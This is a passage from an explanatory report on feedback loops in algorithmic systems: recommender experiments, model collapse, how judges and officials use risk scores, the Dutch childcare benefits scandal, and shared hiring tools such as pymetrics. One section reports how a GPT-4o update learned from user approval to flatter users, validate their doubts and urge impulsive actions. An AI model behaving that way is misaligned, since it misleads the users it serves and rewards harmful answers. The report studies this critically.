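That result is compatible with the finding on Facebook and Instagram, where the margin of error was about 0.03 standard deviations, so an effect this small could have gone unnoticed. Under the new rankings, daily use fell by only 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, but participants reported slightly worse experiences.

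All four experiments changed the feeds of individual users while the rest of each platform stayed the same. They suggest that changing one person's feed has small effects. They could not measure the effects of changing everyone's feed, which might be larger because writers might respond by producing different posts.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A recommender can even learn the wrong lesson from an attempt to reduce its harm. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's attempt to get people to stop watching and go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest.

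During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and their total use by 2.18 percent. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues explain that the system had previously shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that those users would like them. The campaign produced that evidence, and the system then recommended more related content.

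The platform randomised the reminders but not the retraining, so the evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence for the increase. Users might also have formed a habit, but changes in the recommended content after the campaign support the researchers' account.

Ordinary tests can miss such effects because they are short and involve few users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that companies often test a new recommender on a small group while the existing one still shapes most of the training data. This tends to favour the existing system, and the result may change once everyone uses the new one.

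### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

Chatbots can also learn from users' approval. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

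A hypothetical calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *w* exceeds about 0.43. If three changes each add 0.15 to the weight, the flattering answer scores higher only when all three are combined, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

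OpenAI's tests of the finished update also missed the sycophancy, which no pre-launch test measured. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway, finished the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Similarly, checking the health algorithm against costs could not show that costs were the wrong target. OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block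 a release. The episode is good evidence of a misleading proxy, but OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to see whether repeated training would have made the flattery worse.

Models continued to flatter users after that update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, so training on their approval would reward the harmful answers. The 50 percent figure may not apply to the newer models that have replaced many of those in the study.

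### Training on generated data

Models can also learn from their own output, because text and images made by AI end up on the web, where developers collect training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Unusual content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive nonsense.

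Chance alone can make rare cases disappear. Suppose 2 of 1,000 records describe a rare disease, and a model learns this rate perfectly. If it generates 1,000 new records, there is a 14 percent chance that none of them will mention the disease. A model trained only on those records could not bring the disease back. If each model is trained only on the 1,000 records generated by the previous one, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 54 percent after five generations and 71 percent after ten.

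The loss is faster if models exaggerate what is common, as they do when developers set them to favour likely outputs. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of the data, so the odds against drawing one of its members are 9 to 1, and each successive model raises these odds to the power of 1.2. The minority's share falls to 6.7 percent after the first model, 4.1 percent after the second and 2.2 percent after the third.

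In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied image models trained on the output of earlier models. They found that this cycle could reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups even when the first dataset was unbiased. Selecting more representative training examples in each generation reduced the harm.

Keeping the real data makes collapse much less likely. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple regression model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulate, the error after *n* generations is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

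1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast. In the rare disease example, the two original records would always remain in the file. But keeping old data doesn't help a group that was missing from that data, and a developer who collects new web text may not be able to tell which parts people wrote.

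### People who absorb a model's bias

People's own judgement can also be part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. People chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time, a slight bias. A program trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. Much like the regression that imitated COMPAS scores, the program exaggerated a small bias in its training labels.

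New participants then did the task and saw the program's answers. Their own share of "more sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 percent. When people saw other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow in this way. This was partly because the program's answers were more biased than people's, and partly because participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI.

Another experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which mostly depicted financial managers as White men. The share of participants who picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32 to 38 percent after they saw its images.

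These were short laboratory tasks, and the researchers did not train another program on the influenced answers, so the experiments do not show whether the bias would keep growing. The influence could also help, since people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate.

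## How judges, doctors and officials use algorithmic scores

Most judges, doctors and welfare officials may reject a score they disagree with. A model's measured bias is therefore not the bias of the decisions people make with it. Suppose a tool flags a share *f*<sub>*g*</sub> of group *g*. Officials penalise a share *a*<sub>*g*</sub> of the people it flags and a share *b*<sub>*g*</sub> of everyone else. The share of the group they penalise is

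*h*<sub>*g*</sub> = *f*<sub>*g*</sub> × *a*<sub>*g*</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>*g*</sub>) × *b*<sub>*g*</sub>

A test of the tool alone measures whom it flags, but not how officials respond. Suppose it flags 30 percent of both groups, and officials penalise 10 percent of the people it does not flag. If they act on 80 percent of flags in group A and 50 percent in group B, they penalise 31 percent of A and 22 percent of B despite the equal flag rates. Officials can also offset unequal flag rates. If the tool flags 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B, and officials act on 50 percent of flags in A and 80 percent in B while still penalising 10 percent of unflagged people, they penalise 26 percent of A and 24 percent of B.

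Both patterns occur in practice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) covers bail in Kentucky, and Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) covers sentencing in Virginia. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied child-welfare investigations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The table compares what officials did with what would have happened if they had always followed the tool.

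| Place and measure | Always following the tool | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: gap between White and Black defendants in release without money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Virginia: rise in incarceration of young defendants relative to older ones | 15 points | 4 points |
| Allegheny County: gap between Black and White children in the rate of investigation | 20 points | 9 points |

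### Kentucky: a new recommendation, the same score

In 2011, Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 using 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added 1. A court officer phoned the judge, who could learn on the call whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge set bail within minutes. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

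The law did not change how the state calculated the scores, so the recommendation should have made no difference if judges cared only about the prediction. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law recommended nothing, and found that release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of that rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for it. In a later version of the paper that allows for this, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off.

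Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

*p* × *m* > *d* × *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released, *m* is the damage that would do to the judge's reputation, *d* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *k* is the harm to the judge from jailing someone. If *m* is 10, *d* is 0.5 and *k* is 2, the judge demands money bail from anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. If the recommendation halves *m*, because the legislature now shares the blame, the cut-off rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk then goes free, even though the estimated risk is the same.

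The state's choice of threshold also mattered. The legislature recommended leniency for all scores below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases, while judges had previously released only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. Matching existing practice would have required a threshold of 4. Both thresholds could use the same predictions, so an audit of the predictions would not show which one a state had adopted.

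Before the law took effect, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. The recommendation then raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A uniform recommendation can therefore widen a statewide gap even if each judge treats people with the same score alike.

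Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expected less protection from blame. But the link between a judge's caseload and response is not statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. The 2025 version of the paper also has no section on race, so this result deserves more caution than the overall effect.

The recommendation changed bail decisions more than it changed who stayed in jail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. One likely reason for the small increase is that many defendants had already been paying their bail. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the early gains had disappeared by 2016.

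### Virginia: judges with other aims

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offences out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for "low risk". Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion from incarceration. Longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers, so overall incarceration for these offences did not fall. The researchers also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

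Judges departed from the tool most clearly when sentencing young people. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised the score, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Even an accurate score would have left out something the judges valued, because it measured the risk of reconviction, while a sentence also reflects blame. Their overrides partly corrected for this omission but limited how much the tool could reduce crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

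The same freedom allowed racial differences that are harder to defend. In the *Online Appendix* to that paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023), Black defendants received sentences about 15 percent longer than other defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The difference was still about 12 percent among defendants who faced the same judge, so it did not come only from differing habits among judges in different courts, which caused most of the Kentucky gap.

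But the tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, because judges were already sentencing unequally. Disparities did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, Black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than comparable White defendants, and their sentences became 17 percent longer.

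A separate Virginia tool permitted longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders and offered no reduction for low-risk ones, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism for leniency, much like the recommendation in Kentucky.

In an experiment described by Palo Alto University, 340 judges sentenced a hypothetical defendant who was either fairly affluent or poor. Some judges also received a risk assessment, which was the same for both defendants. It made them less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. By drawing their attention to risk, the assessment may have led judges to treat poverty as a sign of risk when they might otherwise have seen it as a reason for sympathy.

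### Deference

People can also follow a biased tool too readily. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people online to act as recruiters for 16 kinds of job. The participants chose among equally qualified White and non-White men, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one group. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates from the two groups about equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

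People deferred so much partly because the candidates were equally qualified. Following the AI did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and no single choice looked unfair, so the bias was visible only across many decisions. Professional recruiters might defer less, especially when the AI recommends someone clearly weaker. But real shortlists also contain many close calls, which a recommendation can decide.

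Expertise only partly protects doctors from misusing AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors reading medical images became much less accurate when an AI made wrong suggestions. In another experiment, wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI. Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but doctors will benefit from better advice only if they know when to take it.

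### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. A model gives the family a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated risk that the county will later remove a child from the home. Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions and found that the screeners more than halved the racial gap that the model alone would have produced. In interviews, the screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the model's limitations.

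A smaller gap does not show that the extra overrides were correct. If the county dismisses a report, it may never learn whether the child was in danger, which is another case of selective labels. The comparison also assumes a fully automatic policy that the county did not use. Cheng and colleagues' results were less clear on accuracy than on disparity.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had a better test of the screeners' judgement, because a technical fault had caused the county's system to display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the call and the family's history that let them notice when a score did not fit. Participants in the hiring experiment had little reason to reject a recommendation, since the candidates were equally qualified.

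### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why a score was high, so they could not tell whether nationality had contributed to it.

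The consequences of a review depended on the law. If parents could not document their full costs or their own contribution, the authority commonly reclaimed the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authority also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over small mistakes.

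A simplified example separates the model's effect from the law's. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and the state pays 80 percent of it. A family that can document only €14,500 has received €400 too much. Under a proportionate rule it would repay €400, but under the all-or-nothing rule it must repay the entire €12,000. Now suppose that a fifth of all families have this kind of gap in their paperwork, and that the model sends 5 percent of Dutch applicants and 10 percent of foreign applicants for review.

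| Average loss per applicant | Dutch | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | €120 | €240 |
| Proportionate rule | €4 | €8 |

The model doubles the loss for foreign applicants under either rule, and the law multiplies everyone's loss by 30. Removing nationality from the model could have equalised the rates of review, but the families still reviewed would have faced the same financial ruin. A proportionate law would have prevented most of the financial damage but left the discrimination in place. Either change would have spared a foreign family most of its loss if the authority reviewed it only because of its nationality, so the harm to such a family was a joint failure of the model and the law.

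Many victims came under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their clients, often on slight evidence. The number of people harmed in the scandal therefore does not show how many errors the model made.

Official inquiries also held several institutions responsible. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality, including in the model, was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament for writing harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month. A further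 parliamentary inquiry in 2024, *Blind to People and the Law*, again blamed all three branches of the state.

Each of these institutions could hold another responsible, because officials applied the rules, judges deferred to the strict reading of those rules, and legislators had left the details to the authority. Reviewers at the end of the process could correct a mistaken suspicion of fraud but had little discretion to reduce the penalty for a missing receipt.

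### A weak sepsis alarm

An organisation can also use a poor tool for years without noticing. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold US hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases. It gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

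A simple accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. At the alert threshold, the model classified about 80 percent of hospitalisations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93 percent correctly. Daily experience could also hide the problem. Doctors diagnosed many of the missed patients themselves, and nothing showed them that the model had failed to raise an alert. When an alert was correct, staff could credit the model even if they had already begun treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

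To discover this, a hospital has to make someone responsible for matching alerts with later diagnoses and with what doctors had already done. For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people who build and manage models in the financial industry. They found that routine monitoring concentrated on the model and its technical metrics and left out much of the surrounding process, including the people who act on the output. The sepsis test covers one hospital system, and Epic has since revised the model, so the figures do not describe its current performance. A hospital that installs the new version still needs to run its own test.

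### When human review corrects a score

Organisations often defend a doubtful score by saying that a person makes the final decision. How often that person overrides the score is poor evidence of whether the review corrects errors. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, 40 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each clear 26 of the 100. A well-informed reviewer clears 20 of the people flagged wrongly and 6 of those flagged correctly. A reviewer who chooses at random clears only about 10 of the people flagged wrongly, along with about 16 of those flagged correctly.

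It is hard to tell from outcomes alone whether judges override a tool because they have information it lacks. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. When the tool recommended an alternative to prison, about 14 percent of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, and almost 26 percent if the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have known something worrying about the people they incarcerated, in which case the same figures would reflect good judgement. Ho also found that judges refused the recommended alternatives more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones, so some overrides may have been well informed and others biased.

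If people review only the cases that a tool flags, they can clear someone it flagged wrongly but cannot find someone it missed. This matters most for programmes that offer help. Seeing more cases is not enough by itself, since doctors corrected little of the bias in the health-cost score.

A right to intervene also doesn't mean that anyone will use it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Managers could review drivers' behavior, but US accident investigators found that they rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the automatic system but relied on it too heavily. A welfare official with a long queue of cases and no explanation of the score may similarly fail to intervene.

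The evidence for human review is strongest where reviewers have relevant information that the model lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did, and the authority to act on it. It is weakest where reviewers have little information besides the score, or where one kind of mistake could get them fired. Reviewers who know more than the model can still make decisions worse if they add their own prejudice.

An organisation can find out which of these it has by asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the score and another afterwards. Comparing the two shows how much the score changes their decisions and whether the effect is the same for each group. The organisation can also withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases, or put wrong scores in training exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Checking whether their overrides are right takes longer, because someone has to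 follow what happens to the people involved, including those whom neither the tool nor the reviewer flagged.

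## Many employers relying on one screening tool

An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply to another firm, where someone else will read the application. This protection weakens if both firms use the same screening software. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or vendor, is already common in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 a single vendor, HireVue, supplied algorithms to over 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and to eight of the ten largest US federal agencies.

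### Three employers and one score

Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, all three reject 12.5 percent of the applicants (½ × ½ × ½). If they use the same score and threshold, all three reject 50 percent. The average applicant receives one and a half rejections in both cases, but with the shared score everyone receives either three or none.

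A rate above 12.5 percent does not prove that employers share a tool, because applicants differ in ability. Suppose three employers each independently reject 20 percent of strong applicants and 80 percent of weak ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each employer rejects half of all applicants, but (0.2³ + 0.8³)/2, or 26 percent, of applicants are rejected by all three.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, add that a shared tool does not necessarily leave more people without work. If the three employers have 100 vacancies each and fill them all, 300 of 1,000 applicants get jobs whichever tools the employers use. The shared score does reduce the number of applicants who pass at least one employer's first screening, from 875 to 500, and it changes who gets the jobs.

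### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

A shared tool can also harm the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm ranks candidates using either its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

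Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to a firm. The Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, recruiters rank the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person each firm hires.

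| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 122.7 |
| Both use the algorithm | 123.9 | 123.9 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if both had kept their recruiters.

This happens because separate recruiters can catch each other's mistakes. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4 percent of the time, and when it does, neither of two firms using it hires that person. A recruiter makes this mistake more often, 14.3 percent of the time, but two firms with separate recruiters both miss the best candidate in only 11.6 percent of cases.

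Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists, for recruiters of any accuracy, if two conditions hold:

- When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either one is still better, on average, than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other kinds of error do not. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description of rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so each firm should use the most accurate one. Keeping recruiters separate also helps less if those at both firms share prejudices, because they will overlook the same people.

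The losses also seem small. In the example above, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if its factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22, and a more accurate algorithm would leave both better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4 percent and another, with three firms, in which each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The model shows that testing a tool at one firm cannot establish its value to all firms, but it gives little reason to expect large losses.

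### Four million applications to pymetrics

Until recently, researchers could not follow the same applicants from one employer to another. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants through online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The 156 employers were mostly large companies, in fields such as finance, manufacturing and technology. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

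Applicants play 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database, so applicants are scored on how closely they resemble existing staff. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and about 58 percent of applications meet that threshold. The researchers treat the rest as rejections, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers probably could not read them all.

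They applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, comparing every group's recommendation rate with that of the most-recommended group. A position had an "adverse impact" on a group if the ratio of the two rates was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | The group's applications to those positions | Missing recommendations |
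|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 115,317 (14.7%) | 29,320 |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 39,986 (25.9%) | 11,513 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 2,081 (1.6%) | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 5,232 (0.8%) | 1,519 |

The last column shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if those positions had recommended it at the same rate as the most-recommended group. Asian applicants have the largest total because they submitted far more applications. As a share of applications, Black applicants lost about twice as many recommendations as Asian applicants (7.5 percent against 3.8 percent). When the researchers compared applicants by race and sex together, 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women.

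These counts are probably too low, since only about 40 percent of applicants stated their race, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did. But the four-fifths rule is a crude test. The study also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so it cannot show whether the models served a legitimate need or whether a less unequal model would have worked as well.

It also cannot explain the disparities, since the games don't ask about race. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggests in Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have known poverty may play it more cautiously. She adds that the employees the models learned from were probably not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

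### How pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions combined, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the rate for White applicants, above the four-fifths threshold. The hypothetical figures below show how pooling positions can hide a disparity.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.75 |
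| Finance | 280 of 700 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.98 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths test, but the pooled results look almost equal because most of the Black applicants chose the position for which the tool recommends more people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives a different example, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs, disfavours them for finance jobs, and the two biases cancel out. This cancellation probably explains less of the pymetrics result, since very few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Pooling can also dilute a large disparity at some positions with small ones at the rest.

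### What the audits and the law measured

The vendor, pymetrics, had passed two outside audits. For BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), it pooled a year of applications to many employers. The impact ratios, which compare each group's recommendation rate with the highest group's rate, were 0.917 for Asian applicants and 0.915 for Black applicants. The auditors passed the tool but said they had not certified it as free of bias.

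Pooling does not explain the result of the earlier audit, from 2020. For *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues checked pymetrics' code and confirmed that the company tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release. But the test used held-out data from past players, not from the people who later applied for the position. A model that narrowly passes on one set of people can fail on another, especially if the job attracts different applicants. Pymetrics funded the audit with a grant paid in advance, and four of its employees co-authored the conference version by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues.

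New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The audit must compare outcomes by race and gender. In effect, employers must measure and publish disparities, but the law sets no limit on them.

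The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool data from all of them. Under federal guidelines on employment discrimination, each job is assessed separately. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors do the same. A vendor that already records the position would need no new data, but some positions would have too few applicants for a reliable test. The law's coverage is also weak because employers have considerable discretion over whether to treat their tools as falling under it.

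Passing a pooled audit may not protect an employer either. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Bana as saying that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". But vendors may also be exposed. In a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, a judge has ruled that the company can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

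Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on the study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). In an earlier white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it removed bias from each algorithm before release and checked it frequently once real applicants were using it. The study's results suggest that those checks missed or did not correct the disparities at many positions.

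### Rejection by every employer

Most people in the data applied to only one position. Of those who applied to four, 10 percent were recommended for none. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent were recommended for none, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. For a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four positions and almost nobody from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found far more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

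Few of these people were assessed by the same model twice, although 42 models served more than one employer. Decisions more often relied on the same game results, because the company stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against an applicant at every client for most of a year.

It is harder to tell how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor. The researchers compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But its designers had made the fictional applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and that alone makes rejections coincide, as the example of strong and weak applicants showed. The comparison therefore cannot separate the vendor's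 effect from that of ability, and the researchers acknowledge having no independent measure of applicants' quality.

They also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, so nobody was shut out of the whole market. Because nobody applies for every job, they also simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with the ones a person had really chosen. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

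### The case for a shared tool

A shared tool may still be better than the recruiters it replaces. A 2020 MIT working paper, cited by HR Dive, found that hiring algorithms could be designed to improve both the diversity and quality of the applicants they select. Separate recruiters can be biased too, and having many of them helps an excluded group only if some are less biased than others. Hedden and Raghavan note that the extra chances under separate tools go to people who can submit many applications, who tend to be wealthier.

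They also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking. The pymetrics study supports this. The researchers could test 939 people against 495 models because a model produces the same output for the same input. Nobody could run that experiment on human recruiters. A correction to a shared model also reaches every employer that uses it.

This advantage depends on access, which pymetrics granted voluntarily but most vendors do not. If nobody outside the company can test a shared tool, its faults can reach employers as easily as its corrections do. Recruiters may then follow the tool's recommendations, as participants did in the hiring experiment described earlier. Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee that the tools' faults will be independent either, because vendors that build on the same language model may all inherit its racial biases.

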